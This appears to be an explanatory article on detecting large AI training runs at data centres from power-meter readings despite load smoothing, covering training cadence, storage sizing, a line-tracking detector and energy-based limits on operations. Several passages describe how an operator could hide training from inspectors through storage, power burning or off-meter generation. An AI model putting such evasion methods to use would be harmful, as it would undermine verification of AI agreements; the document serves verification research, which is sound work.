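# What Power and Heat Measurements Still Show About AI Training After Load Smoothing

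## What does smoothing do to the power draw of AI training?

Training an AI model means running computation that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training the largest models takes thousands of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips that do most of the arithmetic) working in sync for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, either for live users or in offline batches. The same chips in the same buildings can do both, but the power draw of a large training run rises and falls about once a second, by tens of megawatts at a big site, and ordinary inference doesn't produce these regular swings. A power meter on the incoming cable could therefore help distinguish training from inference. Data centre operators now install equipment that removes much of the swings before they reach the meter, mostly for reasons unrelated to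 secrecy.

### Who would read the meter

If states agree to pause training runs above a certain size, or to cap the number of arithmetic operations a run may use, each state will want evidence that the others comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of large amounts of computing are what the operator says they are, and checking that there is no large undeclared use, whether in hidden data centres or inside known ones. The paper considers only uses that involve thousands of high-end chips running for several months, which excludes small projects.

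A power meter is mainly useful for inspecting known data centres. When an operator declares that a site does inference, an inspector needs to check independently whether some of the work is training. Chips could log their own activity, network taps could record the traffic between them, and staff could report what the site does. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, object that these methods rely on hardware under the operator's control or on the operator's own staff. An inspector can instead clamp a meter onto an input cable of an existing building, seal it against tampering and choose how often it takes a reading. The meter also records nothing about the model, the data or the code, which matters if states are to allow the meter at all.

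It is still an immature tool, though. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and good models of how much power a given workload should draw among the unsolved problems, and they expect that an operator could get around such checks until research advances a good deal. The operator also controls everything between the chips and the meter, which is where smoothing happens.

### Where the swing comes from

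In each iteration of a large training run, software divides a small batch of training data among the accelerator chips. Each chip runs its share through the model, measures the error in the predictions, and works backwards to find how each weight should change to reduce the error. These proposed changes, called gradients, differ from chip to chip, so the chips exchange and sum them in a step called an all-reduce. Every chip then applies the same update. No chip can start the next iteration until the slowest one has finished.

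Power follows this cycle closely. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, report that a chip draws close to its thermal design power (its rated sustained maximum) while it computes, and can fall close to its idle power while it communicates. This repeating rise and fall is the training cadence. Ko and Zhu (2025) built a model of it to study risks to the grid in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, and Kimpson and colleagues adopt the same model. In the model, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Power is high for 55 to 80% of each cycle and drops by about 30% of its peak for the rest.

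Those are mid-range values. *Electrical considerations with large AI compute* (Bizo, 2025), written for the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute, estimates that the power draw of a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips can, in the worst case, jump from 60 or 70 kW to more than 150 kW. According to Choukse and colleagues, the rate of the swings also varies with the scale of the job, from about once a second to once every tens of seconds.

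The all-reduce makes the power draw of thousands of chips rise and fall together, though not in perfect alignment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW site at Meta with about 83,000 GB200 chips, where the power peaks of different chips were milliseconds apart even in synchronous training. Differences that small blur the edges of a one-second cycle but otherwise barely change it, and the engineers still had to deal with large swings across the whole data centre. Asynchronous training, in which chips update the weights without waiting for each other, would stop the chips from swinging together, but Choukse and colleagues say it harms accuracy and convergence.

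Inference has no equivalent of the all-reduce. A chip that serves users shifts between processing a prompt in a burst of computation, generating the answer piece by piece at lower power, and sitting idle. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) builds simulated site loads from these transitions. Users send requests at irregular times, and serving software adds requests to the working batch and removes them at every step, so even a single machine's power draw has no regular cycle. Across many machines, the fluctuations largely cancel. If 1,000 machines each vary by 1 kW, their total varies by 1,000 kW when they vary in step, but by only about 32 kW when they vary independently, because independent fluctuations add up as the square root of their number.

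Kimpson and colleagues had no measured inference load for a whole site and wrote their own model, choosing amplitudes that made inference noisy. Industry accounts do support this picture of real inference. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) attributes repeated facility-scale fluctuations to training and says that inference does not create similar patterns. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, a review of energy storage by Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026), likewise describes inference demand as comparatively smooth. These sources all concern ordinary serving, and none claims that an operator could not deliberately run inference in lockstep.

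### Three kinds of smoothing

Smoothing here means anything that reduces the power swings at the meter. It can happen at the chip, in the rack, or where the site connects to the grid.

**At the chip.** NVIDIA's GB200 has firmware settings that limit how fast its power can rise or fall and keep it above a minimum floor. Another setting, the stop delay, holds the chip at that floor for a while after its work ends. When it has no useful work, the chip burns power to stay at the floor. Software can do much the same without the firmware. Meta's version runs dummy arithmetic in the gaps between real work, using up to nearly 800 W per chip, and backs off when it detects that the real work needs the hardware. Ardestani and colleagues report that this reduces the training job's performance by less than 3%.

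Capacitors or batteries in the rack, beside the power supplies, can smooth the load without deliberately wasting energy. They charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute. Capacitors fill about half the volume of NVIDIA's newer GB300 power supply and store 65 joules per GPU. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply with a battery, which turns jumps of a few milliseconds into ramps of thirty seconds or more. Choukse and colleagues think the rack is the best place for storage. Averaging over more machines usually makes a load steadier, but machines in a synchronous job draw the most power at the same time. Placing storage farther upstream therefore gains nothing from averaging and exposes more equipment to the swings.

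Larger smoothing systems sit at the site connection, in parallel with the whole data centre. Designers pair batteries with supercapacitors because a battery holds a lot of energy but copes poorly with sustained rapid cycling, while a supercapacitor reacts quickly but soon runs empty (*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations*, 2026). In *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor*, Ko, Zhu and Shim (2025) use a filter to split the load at 0.2 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds, sending the faster part to the supercapacitor and the slower part to the battery.

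Operators can combine these methods. Utility Dive, a trade publication, describes an NVIDIA scheme that caps power as a job starts, uses energy storage while the job runs, and switches the chips to a "power burner" mode at the end so that the load tapers off.

### Why honest operators smooth

Choukse and colleagues find that most of the fluctuation in a real training trace lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which overlaps with the grid's natural frequencies. Long transmission lines have natural oscillations below 1 Hz, and neighbouring generating units can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5 Hz. A load that fluctuates at one of these frequencies can build up an oscillation much larger than the fluctuation itself. In January 2019, they report, a faulty generating unit in Florida drove the grid with about 200 MW and set off oscillations that ended only when the unit went out of service. Turbine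 shafts also have resonances, mostly from about 7 Hz upwards, and prolonged resonance can fatigue or break the shafts.

Grid operators also restrict how quickly a load may change. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports limits of 10 MW per minute in Alberta and 60 MW per minute in Denmark, and a training run without smoothing can exceed either limit within a second. On site, Bizo warns that backup generators may wear out early or fail if the load keeps jumping from about half of design capacity to more than 80% and back. According to *EasyRider*, some proposed data centres have already failed to get approval because of the instability.

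An inspector who finds smoothing equipment therefore learns very little, because NVIDIA builds it into the chips and the power supplies, and Ardestani and colleagues note that their cluster can host either training or inference. If operators bought the equipment separately for each purpose, finding it at a site said to do only inference would be some evidence of training, since inference has no regular power swing to smooth.

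### An example site

The example site used here draws 100 MW at the meter. Its PUE (power usage effectiveness, total electricity divided by the part that reaches the computers) is 1.25, so the computers get 80 MW and the other 20 MW goes to cooling and losses. This is slightly less efficient than Meta's site, where planners allotted 2.7 MW of each 3 MW feed to computing equipment, a ratio of 1.11. Meta previously allotted 2.5 MW, a ratio of 1.2. At the Meta cluster's ratio of chips to power, 100 MW would run about 55,000 GB200 chips. The example site's operator declares that all of its chips do inference.

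If the chips were training, a 30% dip in the computers' power would swing the load by 24 MW. How much storage would be needed to flatten the swing if it repeated once a second, with power high for 65% of each cycle?

Call the swing ΔP, the length of a cycle T, and the fraction of the cycle at high power d. A perfectly flat meter reads the average, which lies d·ΔP above the low level. During the high part the load exceeds this average by (1 − d)·ΔP, and it does so for a time d·T. The store has to supply the difference:

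E = ΔP × d × (1 − d) × T

In the low part, the load is d·ΔP below the average for a time (1 − d)·T, and the store recharges with the same energy, E. For the example site, E is 24 MW × 0.65 × 0.35 × 1 s = 5.46 megajoules, or about 1.5 kWh.

To keep the meter reading steady during a single interruption, the energy store must absorb the drop in power, ΔP, for the length of the interruption, t, so the energy it absorbs is E = ΔP × t. For a daily sine wave, the energy above the average is the peak-to-trough swing times the period, divided by 2π.

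| Change in the load | Working | Storage needed to flatten it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 MW swing every second, high for 65% of the cycle | 24 MW × 0.65 × 0.35 × 1 s | 1.5 kWh |
| 60 MW dip lasting one minute | 60 MW × 1/60 h | 1 MWh |
| 60 MW stop lasting 30 minutes | 60 MW × 0.5 h | 30 MWh |
| Daily sine wave, 24 MW from peak to trough | 24 MW × 24 h ÷ 2π | 92 MWh |

The one-minute dip represents a checkpoint, when the run pauses to save its state so that it can resume after a failure. The half-hour stop represents a failure and restart. Both rows assume that the computers' power draw falls by three quarters when the work stops. The last row represents the kind of daily rise and fall in power that follows users' waking hours. An operator disguising a training site as an inference site would want to imitate that pattern rather than remove it, but the battery would be the same size.

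The swings in the top and bottom rows are both 24 MW, but the bottom one needs about 60,000 times as much storage, nearly all because it lasts longer.

The storage requirement in the first row, about 1.5 kWh, is small enough to worry an inspector slightly. NVIDIA's power supply already includes 65 joules of storage per GPU, which comes to about 1 kWh across 55,000 chips, or two thirds of the requirement. The store also has to deliver 8.4 MW and then absorb 15.6 MW about 86,000 times a day, so capacitors suit the job better than batteries. The requirement varies with the run. A 40 MW swing would need 2.5 kWh, and a 24 MW swing that repeated every 20 seconds would need 30 kWh. Even 30 kWh is tiny beside the other rows, so hiding the cadence alone does not take a very large store. Kimpson and colleagues concede that a store large enough to flatten the load entirely would erase any passive signature,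 but they do not model one.

Complying with ramp limits requires more storage. If 60 MW of load vanished at once and the site had to reduce its draw at Alberta's limit of 10 MW per minute, the reduction would take six minutes and the storage would absorb 3 MWh. Under Denmark's limit, it would take one minute and the storage would absorb 0.5 MWh. An operator could therefore own a few megawatt-hours of storage solely to meet ramp limits, and that would also be enough to fill an occasional one-minute dip.

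The 92 MWh of storage in the last row would be a large purchase, but not an unusual one. Mohammadi and colleagues list site batteries rated from megawatts to hundreds of megawatts, which run for minutes to hours and provide backup power or reduce peak demand. Slow features are therefore harder to hide than fast ones, but not impossible.

### What storage cannot do

Storage moves energy in time. Whatever the computers consume still has to come through the meter, earlier or later:

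energy through the meter = energy used by the site + change in the energy stored + losses in the store

An energy store of capacity E can therefore shift the average power over a period by at most E divided by the length of that period. Over one minute, 1 MWh can hide 60 MW. Over 30 days, a 92 MWh battery that starts full and ends empty lowers the average by 0.13 MW, about an eighth of one percent of the example site's draw. The battery barely changes the total energy measured over a month, though estimating how much training that energy could support takes a separate calculation.

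Burning power needs no storage, so it can fill a long dip as easily as a short one, as long as the chips are in working order. But it always increases total electricity use, which an operator hiding a dip would then have to explain. Filling the low part of every cycle at the example site would take 8.4 MW around the clock, roughly a tenth of the computers' power. Choukse and colleagues simulated an overhead of 10.5% with the floor at 90% of the chips' rated power.

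The energy balance holds only if the meter records all the power that enters the site. It would miss power from a gas turbine or fuel cell behind the meter, so an inspector who relies on totals has to meter that supply as well. Such generation is becoming normal. Song and colleagues report that since December 2025, Ireland's grid operator has required data centres of 10 MVA or more to provide generation on site or nearby.

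## Does any of the fast rhythm get through smoothing?

The training cadence is the most convenient evidence an inspector could get from a power meter. It appears within minutes, and the inspector can use it without knowing how many chips the site has or how efficiently they run. A good enough meter might still detect the cadence if smoothing only shrinks it, but if smoothing removes it completely, the inspector has to rely on evidence that takes longer to collect, such as total energy and long interruptions.

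### Finding the cadence without smoothing

Kimpson and colleagues tested how well a meter can distinguish training from declared inference, using simulated five-minute power recordings. One dominant workload at the simulated site accounts for 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (short further training of a finished model) share the rest. The dominant workload is training in half of the recordings and inference in the other half. The small jobs run in both halves, so the detector has to find the large training run rather than just any training.

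The main difficulty is that the cadence drifts. Every iteration waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run, sometimes by tens of percent for hours. A simple test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency caught 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% when the cadence wandered by about 0.4 Hz. The paper therefore adapts a line tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for following a faint tone whose pitch changes. It works as follows:

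1. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, calculate how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, in 23 bins that are 0.0625 Hz wide.
3. Divide each bin by the median bin of its frame and take the logarithm. A bin that contains a regular rhythm gets a high value, while a general rise in the site's fluctuations changes nothing.
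4. Choose one bin per frame so that the resulting path has the highest total, subtracting one point for every bin the path moves between frames. The path can then follow a slow drift but can't jump freely to whichever bin happens to be highest.
5. Divide the total by the number of frames and compare this score with a threshold.

Written out, the score is the average over frames of

ln(strength of the chosen bin ÷ median strength in that frame) − number of bins moved

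The tracker finds a best path in every recording, even one of inference, where the path only connects random peaks. In one inference example, that path scored 0.73. The threshold for detecting training is about 0.91, which only 1% of the simulated inference recordings exceed. At that threshold, the tracker found every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs when it drifted by 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested.

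A fairly basic meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over at most half a second. Averaging over a full second lowered detection to 32%, because each reading then covers about one whole cycle and the highs cancel the lows. Two readings a second is too slow to measure cadences above 1 Hz correctly, but these appear in the data as false lower frequencies, which the tracker still finds. A meter that filters out variation too fast for its sampling rate would remove these cadences, so it would need about 3.4 readings a second.

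Operators who disguise the rhythm can avoid detection in many five-minute windows, but a full day of observation still catches at least 87% of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

### How much smoothing the tracker tolerates

These results all assume that the equipment between the chips and the meter passes the swing through unchanged. To test partial smoothing, Kimpson and colleagues added a notch filter, which weakens only a band of frequencies around a chosen centre. Removing half of the signal at the centre lowered detection by at most two percentage points. Removing 90 to 100% of it, with the centre at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, roughly halved detection, to between 45 and 63%. Even a complete notch didn't bring detection to zero, probably because the test cadences ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 Hz and many were far from the centre.

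Even if energy storage completely flattened the load at the incoming cable, a case the paper does not model, the power swings would remain inside the site. The storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training to cancel them, so a meter on the storage's own cable would record the rhythm. This works for a battery that serves the whole site or a row of racks. If the storage is inside the racks, the inspector has to measure much closer to the chips.

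### What real equipment leaves

The best measurements come from the battery-based rack power supply in *EasyRider*, which a Stanford group built as a 10 kW prototype. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes its filter in detail. In a laboratory test with a rapidly varying load, the measured output closely matched that of a first-order low-pass filter with a time constant of 10 seconds. After a sudden change in load, the output of such a filter covers 63% of the gap in 10 seconds and 95% in 30 seconds, which explains why the prototype takes about 30 seconds to settle.

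A first-order filter with time constant τ shrinks a swing at frequency f by a factor of

√(1 + (2πfτ)²)

which is close to 2πfτ when the cycle is much shorter than the time constant. For 10 seconds and 1 Hz, the factor is 63. This is a calculation from the fitted filter, since neither paper gives a measured figure at 1 Hz. The prototype also contains a passive filter made of coils and capacitors, but this acts only above about 4 Hz and leaves a 1 Hz swing as it is.

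Installing more of these power supplies doesn't make the percentage ripple any smaller, because the racks in a synchronous run swing together.

The designers also aimed only to satisfy the grid operator, which they assumed would allow the load to change by 10% of rated power per second and would restrict fluctuations above 2 Hz. At the 100 MW example site, a smooth 1 Hz ripple of about 3 MW from peak to trough would meet both limits. The prototype leaves a much smaller ripple, but an operator who smooths only to meet the grid's limits has no reason to match it.

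Smoothing is harder with a site battery, because it must cancel the swing from a distance. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (Lyu, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 300 MW battery beside a training site whose load varied by up to 375 MW. The controller measures the current that the computers draw, corrects for the signal delay, and has the battery supply the opposite fluctuation. This reduced fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 Hz by 90 to 96% across several training loads, grid conditions and signal delays. Without the delay correction, a lag of about 10 milliseconds was enough to spoil the smoothing. In some cases the battery also increased the fluctuations above 10 Hz, although there was little power at those frequencies to begin with.

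A slow battery does much worse. The battery in *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* responds to commands with a time constant of 0.25 seconds. If it were used to cancel a 1 Hz swing directly, about 84% of the swing would remain, because much of the battery's response would arrive too late. The supercapacitor in the same study has a time constant of 0.015 seconds and would leave about 9%. The simulations gave broadly similar results. A battery working alone removed the slow changes in a 50 MW load but left large spikes whenever the workload changed.

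There is less evidence about the accelerator makers' own smoothing features. Lyu and colleagues cite a Google report that changes to the compiler for its TPU chips reduced the size of power fluctuations by 47%. The capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 power supplies hold about two thirds of the energy needed to flatten the example site's swing, so at least 8 MW of the swing would remain. *EasyRider* reports that these capacitors can handle interruptions of up to 60 milliseconds, which suggests that even more would remain in a one-second cycle. With the 90% power floor that Choukse and colleagues simulated, the chips' draw can still vary by up to 10% of their rated power, or about 8 MW at the example site.

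The table shows the example site's 24 MW swing after each of these reductions. The reductions in the first four rows cover a range of frequencies, so they are only a rough guide to what happens at 1 Hz.

| Smoothing | Basis for the figure | Reduction | Left of a 24 MW swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's compiler changes | Google, cited by Lyu and colleagues | 47% | 13 MW |
| Grid-forming site battery | A vendor, cited by Lyu and colleagues | 40–60% | 10–14 MW |
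| One site battery deployment | Its manufacturer, cited by Lyu and colleagues | 70% | 7 MW |
| Site battery with delay correction | Simulation by Lyu and colleagues | 90–96% | 1–2.4 MW |
| GB300 capacitors alone | Calculated from stored energy | At most two thirds | 8 MW or more |
| Stanford rack battery | Calculated from the filter that Jensen and colleagues fitted | 63 times | 380 kW |

None of these is a measurement of the 1 Hz ripple at the meter of a full-size training site, which would be the most useful number for an inspector.

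### Can a meter find what is left?

Suppose the example site smooths its load with a first-order filter whose time constant is 30 seconds, three times that of the Stanford prototype. A 1 Hz swing then shrinks by a factor of 2π × 30, or about 188. A 24 MW sine-wave swing would shrink to about 130 kW, or 0.13% of the site's draw. The real swing has sharper steps, so about 180 kW would remain.

A ripple this small can still be detectable, because the tracker compares the cadence with neighbouring frequencies and a filter of this kind weakens those too. It weakens fast fluctuations more than slow ones (by a factor of 57 at 0.3 Hz and 320 at 1.7 Hz), but the slope is regular, so an inspector could correct for it. The notch, by contrast, weakens the cadence but leaves much of the surrounding band unchanged.

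The filter can't weaken anything that enters after it, such as random error in the meter. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the training load's irregular fluctuations in the search band were about a thousand times stronger than the meter error in squared units, so smoothing would have to shrink them by a factor of about 30 before the meter error mattered as much. By this reasoning, a site battery that shrinks fluctuations at every frequency in the band by a factor of 10 to 25 might do little to prevent detection, while the rack battery's factor of 63 would start to hinder it. The paper tested detection only with the notch, so this is not an established result.

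How bad would the meter error be at the example site? The simulations assume a random error of about 0.5% per reading, which is an illustrative value rather than a measured one. On a 100 MW load that is 500 kW, nearly four times the size of the ripple. But the error is random and the ripple repeats, so combining many readings favours the ripple. At 20 readings a second, a 16-second frame holds 320 of them. For N readings, a ripple of amplitude A (half its peak-to-trough size) and an error of σ, the strength of the ripple in its bin relative to the error is

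N × A² ÷ (4σ²) = 320 × 64² ÷ (4 × 500²) ≈ 1.3

with A and σ in kilowatts. The ripple is therefore about as strong as the error within a single frame, which isn't enough to detect it reliably.

### Watching for longer

The error's strength in a bin varies from frame to frame by about as much as its average. If the inspector averages M frames, this variation shrinks by a factor of √M, while the ripple's contribution stays the same. After about ten frames, which take less than three minutes, the 130 kW ripple would be four standard deviations above the error.

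A ripple one-tenth as large, 13 kW, has one-hundredth of the strength, because strength is proportional to the square of amplitude. The inspector would need 10,000 times as many frames to reach the same confidence, which would take about 17 days.

If the cadence stayed at exactly one frequency, the inspector could do much better by treating the whole recording as one long frame. A longer frame has narrower frequency bins, so the random error spreads over more of them while a steady wave stays in one. The ratio of ripple power to error power in that bin therefore grows in proportion to the length of the recording. Detecting a ripple ten times smaller would then take a recording only 100 times as long, or a few hours.

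The smallest detectable ripple therefore shrinks with the square root of the observation time if the cadence is fixed, but only with the fourth root if it wanders. A full-day recording is 288 times longer than a five-minute one, so it could let the inspector find a ripple 17 times smaller with a fixed cadence, but only about 4 times smaller with a wandering one.

Real training is probably closer to the wandering case. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, the length of each iteration varies randomly by about 10%, in addition to the slow drift. This random variation alone spreads a 1 Hz cadence over about 0.06 Hz, the width of one of the tracker's bins, so frames much longer than 16 seconds would help little.

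Even the 17-day estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the inspector already knows which bins to average. The tracker has to find the path from the data, which gets harder as the ripple sinks below the error in every frame. The estimate also ignores everything on the site except the computers. The example site spends 20 MW on cooling and losses, and rack batteries don't smooth the pumps, fans and compressors. If that equipment fluctuates by even 1% at around 1 Hz, it could hide a 130 kW ripple. The simulations treat cooling only as a slow drift outside the search band, so an inspector would need measurements from a real site to know how much the equipment fluctuates near 1 Hz.

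Watching for longer also brings more false alarms. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate per window would flag a site running only inference about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into a single test. For each window, they calculate p, the share of simulated inference windows that score at least as high, and convert it into a factor of 1 ÷ (2√p). They multiply the factors and raise an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000. For inference the factor averages one, so if the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays at or below one in a thousand however long the inspector watches. In 2,000 simulated days of inference, the test raised three false alarms.

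A strong line crosses the limit quickly. A window with p = 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, so five such windows in a row multiply the product by 3,125. On an inference site, the factor averages one, but the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window because many small losses outweigh the occasional large gain. If a line is too faint to raise the scores enough to offset this loss, the test will probably never flag the site.

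### Other loads that repeat

A line near 1 Hz shows that a large part of the load is repeating, but the cause may be something other than training. Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers that use more information than the tracker's score. They used recordings of several other workloads, including a computing loop unrelated to AI and inference requests that arrive in regular bursts. Every classifier labelled at least 97% of these recordings as training. A faster or more precise meter can't distinguish two workloads that produce the same power trace.

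Some ordinary inference may also have this kind of rhythm. The paper's examples are servers that only process prompts, when demand is sustained, and offline batches such as bulk evaluations of a model, where the chips may repeatedly run the same steps together. The rhythm is therefore better evidence against an operator who declares live chat traffic than against one who declares offline batches. To check a declaration of offline batches, the inspector would need to know what meter readings that work normally produces.

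Chips can also produce a rhythm of their own. On a single NVIDIA A100, the power-control system causes an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varies, which is within the tracker's search band. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different chips aren't synchronised and their oscillations largely cancel. With 55,000 chips, the training swing would be about 235 times (the square root of 55,000) larger relative to these oscillations than it is on a single chip. An inspector could also list the known oscillations of each site's equipment and discount them, as gravitational-wave astronomers do with their detectors, but would need access to the hardware to make the list.

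All of the detection rates come from synthetic recordings, which is a larger weakness. The training model uses published values for the cadence and depth of the swing, but Ko and Zhu could compare it with real sites only qualitatively, because operators keep site-scale measurements private. The 1% false-alarm rate holds only if real inference resembles the paper's model of it. An inspector would have to set the threshold using recordings from the site, made when the inspector had other assurance that no large training run was under way.

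Tests on one chip can't fill the gap, because a lone A100 has no other chips to wait for. Its cadence changed its power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter but don't yet have the hardware.

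## How much training can a measured amount of electricity pay for?

Smoothing can hide the training cadence, but it barely changes how much electricity a site uses in a month. Every arithmetic operation costs some energy, so the total on the meter limits how many operations the chips could have done. Limits on AI training can use the same unit. US Executive Order 14110, for example, temporarily required developers to report models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. An inspector with an ordinary electricity meter can therefore ask whether a run of that size was possible at all:

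operations ≤ energy at the chips ÷ lowest plausible energy per operation

The measured electricity sets an upper limit on the number of operations the chips could have performed. The true count is usually much lower, because chips use electricity while they wait and most operations use more energy than the minimum. A low enough total rules out a large training run, but a high total is only weak evidence of one, because the site may have used the energy for something else.

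### A run of 10²⁶ operations at the example site

Suppose the example site, which draws 100 MW at the meter and delivers 80 MW to the computers, uses NVIDIA's H100, the generation before the GB200. A server with eight H100s has a rated maximum of 10.2 kW, so 80 MW could power about 7,840 servers, or 62,700 chips.

NVIDIA's data sheet lists a peak of 1,979 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second for the 16-bit number formats common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because the model contains zeros in a fixed pattern. Without sparsity, the peak is about 989 trillion FLOP a second per chip, or 6.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second for the whole site.

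No real run sustains the peak. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves, and Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches about 50%. At 40%, the time needed for 10²⁶ operations is

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 6.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 4.0 million seconds

or 47 days, and 100 MW over 47 days is about 112 GWh. At full utilisation, the run would take 19 days and 45 GWh. An inspector who wants to rule the run out should start from 45 GWh, since the operator may be more efficient than expected.

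### What the servers really draw

The calculation so far assumes that every server draws its rated power, which favours the operator. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power drawn by an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The server drew 1.86 kW when idle and a median of 7.92 kW, with a peak of 8.4 kW, while training a 13-billion-parameter language model. Even a stress test that loaded the accelerators, the ordinary processors and the memory together reached only 8.5 kW.

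If servers draw 7.9 kW rather than their rated 10.2 kW, 80 MW can run about 81,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would finish the run in 36 days and use 87 GWh instead of 112 GWh. An inspector who relied on rated power would therefore underestimate the maximum amount of training that the electricity could support.

The same experiments show why the number of operations can't be inferred from energy use alone. Latif and colleagues trained one image classifier twice, with 200 passes through the same data each time. With batches of 512 images, the server drew 4.7 kW for nearly 27 hours and used 123 kWh. With batches of 4,096 images, it drew 6.3 kW for about five hours and used 30 kWh. Both runs did about the same amount of useful arithmetic, but the one that drew less power used four times as much energy.

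Measurements of one server don't show how a large cluster behaves. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines the Brookhaven data with published benchmark measurements from runs on up to 64 H100 servers. Even the most demanding workloads averaged no more than 76% of rated power. The paper also fits a model in which power starts at the idle level and rises towards a limit as computation per training step increases. The model predicted the energy use of four unseen workloads with an average error of about 5%. On the workloads used to build it, the error was about 11%, compared with 37% for estimates based on the servers' rated power.

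That is good accuracy for someone who already knows the workload. An inspector has to infer the workload from the power, which is harder because the curve levels off. In the benchmark data, a 64-server run of GPT-3 did about 40 times as many operations per server in each step as an eight-server run of Llama 70B, yet both averaged 7.7 kW per server. The measured runs are also far smaller than commercial ones, which Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge may behave differently.

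### From the site meter to the chip

Only part of the electricity at the meter goes to arithmetic. PUE accounts for cooling and site losses, but not for the electricity that fans, ordinary processors, memory and network equipment use inside the servers. The chips also draw idle power whether or not they have work.

Subtracting too much electricity for these uses is more dangerous than subtracting too little, because the inspector may then declare a run impossible when it took place. Subtracting too little raises the ceiling on possible training, so the inspector fails to rule out some runs that never happened. The table shows how the energy needed for 10²⁶ operations on H100s falls as the inspector makes assumptions more favourable to the operator. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

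| Assumption | Energy per operation | Energy for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Rated server power, 40% utilisation, PUE of 1.25 | 4.0 pJ | 112 GWh |
| Full utilisation | 1.6 pJ | 45 GWh |
| Servers draw 7.9 kW instead of 10.2 kW | 1.25 pJ | 35 GWh |
| No cooling or site losses (PUE of 1) | 1.0 pJ | 28 GWh |
| No server overhead, only the chips' rated 700 W each | 0.71 pJ | 20 GWh |

Utilisation affects the ceiling most. Ignoring cooling and site losses raises it by only 25%, and a smaller error in the PUE changes it less. If the operator declared a PUE of 1.25 but the site's actual PUE was 1.11, like Meta's, the computers would get 90 MW instead of 80 MW and the inspector's ceiling would be about 11% too low.

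The inspector also has to know which losses the PUE includes. Newkirk and colleagues define PUE to include power distribution, but in a worked example they assume a PUE of 1.1 and a further 10% for conversion and switching losses. The example's hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s uses 49 GWh in 90 days according to the fitted model, or 68 GWh at rated power. If an operator's PUE already includes conversion losses, subtracting them again would make the ceiling on training too low.

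Any generator that bypasses the meter has the same effect, possibly on a much larger scale, though measuring the heat leaving the site provides a partial check.

An operator could go below even 20 GWh by running the chips at a lower voltage. A circuit's switching energy is proportional to the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% would save about 19% of that energy. Each chip would do fewer operations per second but more per joule.

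### The price of an operation

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a chip's power as

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, how far the data has to travel and the voltage. Clock speed affects it only indirectly, because higher clock speeds generally need higher voltage. At a fixed voltage, a faster clock increases power and operations per second in the same proportion, so the energy per operation stays the same.

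The researchers measured these effects on an NVIDIA A100, the generation before the H100. They ran matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory location. The combination that used the least energy, 8-bit integers that were all zero, took 0.786 pJ per operation. The one that used the most, 32-bit numbers chosen to make the circuits switch as much as possible, took 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much. Number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, data values by a factor of 1.9, and memory location by only 4%. The researchers couldn't control the voltage, so they assumed it changed the energy by a factor of about 1.5.

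In 16-bit formats, the A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take 31 to 61 GWh for the chips alone. The H100's figure of 20 GWh comes from its specifications, not from measurement, and specifications tend to overstate performance. For example, in uninterrupted 16-bit multiplication, the A100 reached 247 trillion operations a second out of an advertised 312 trillion.

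These energy figures include idle power because they divide all of the chip's energy by the number of operations. An inspector who has already subtracted idle power needs to use the marginal energy instead, which is the extra energy one more operation uses on a chip that is already on. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by replacing idle time with increasing amounts of work in a fixed ten-second window. The marginal energy per operation was 0.77 pJ in a 16-bit format and 0.53 pJ for 8-bit integers. Subtracting idle power and then dividing by the higher, all-inclusive figure would count idle power twice.

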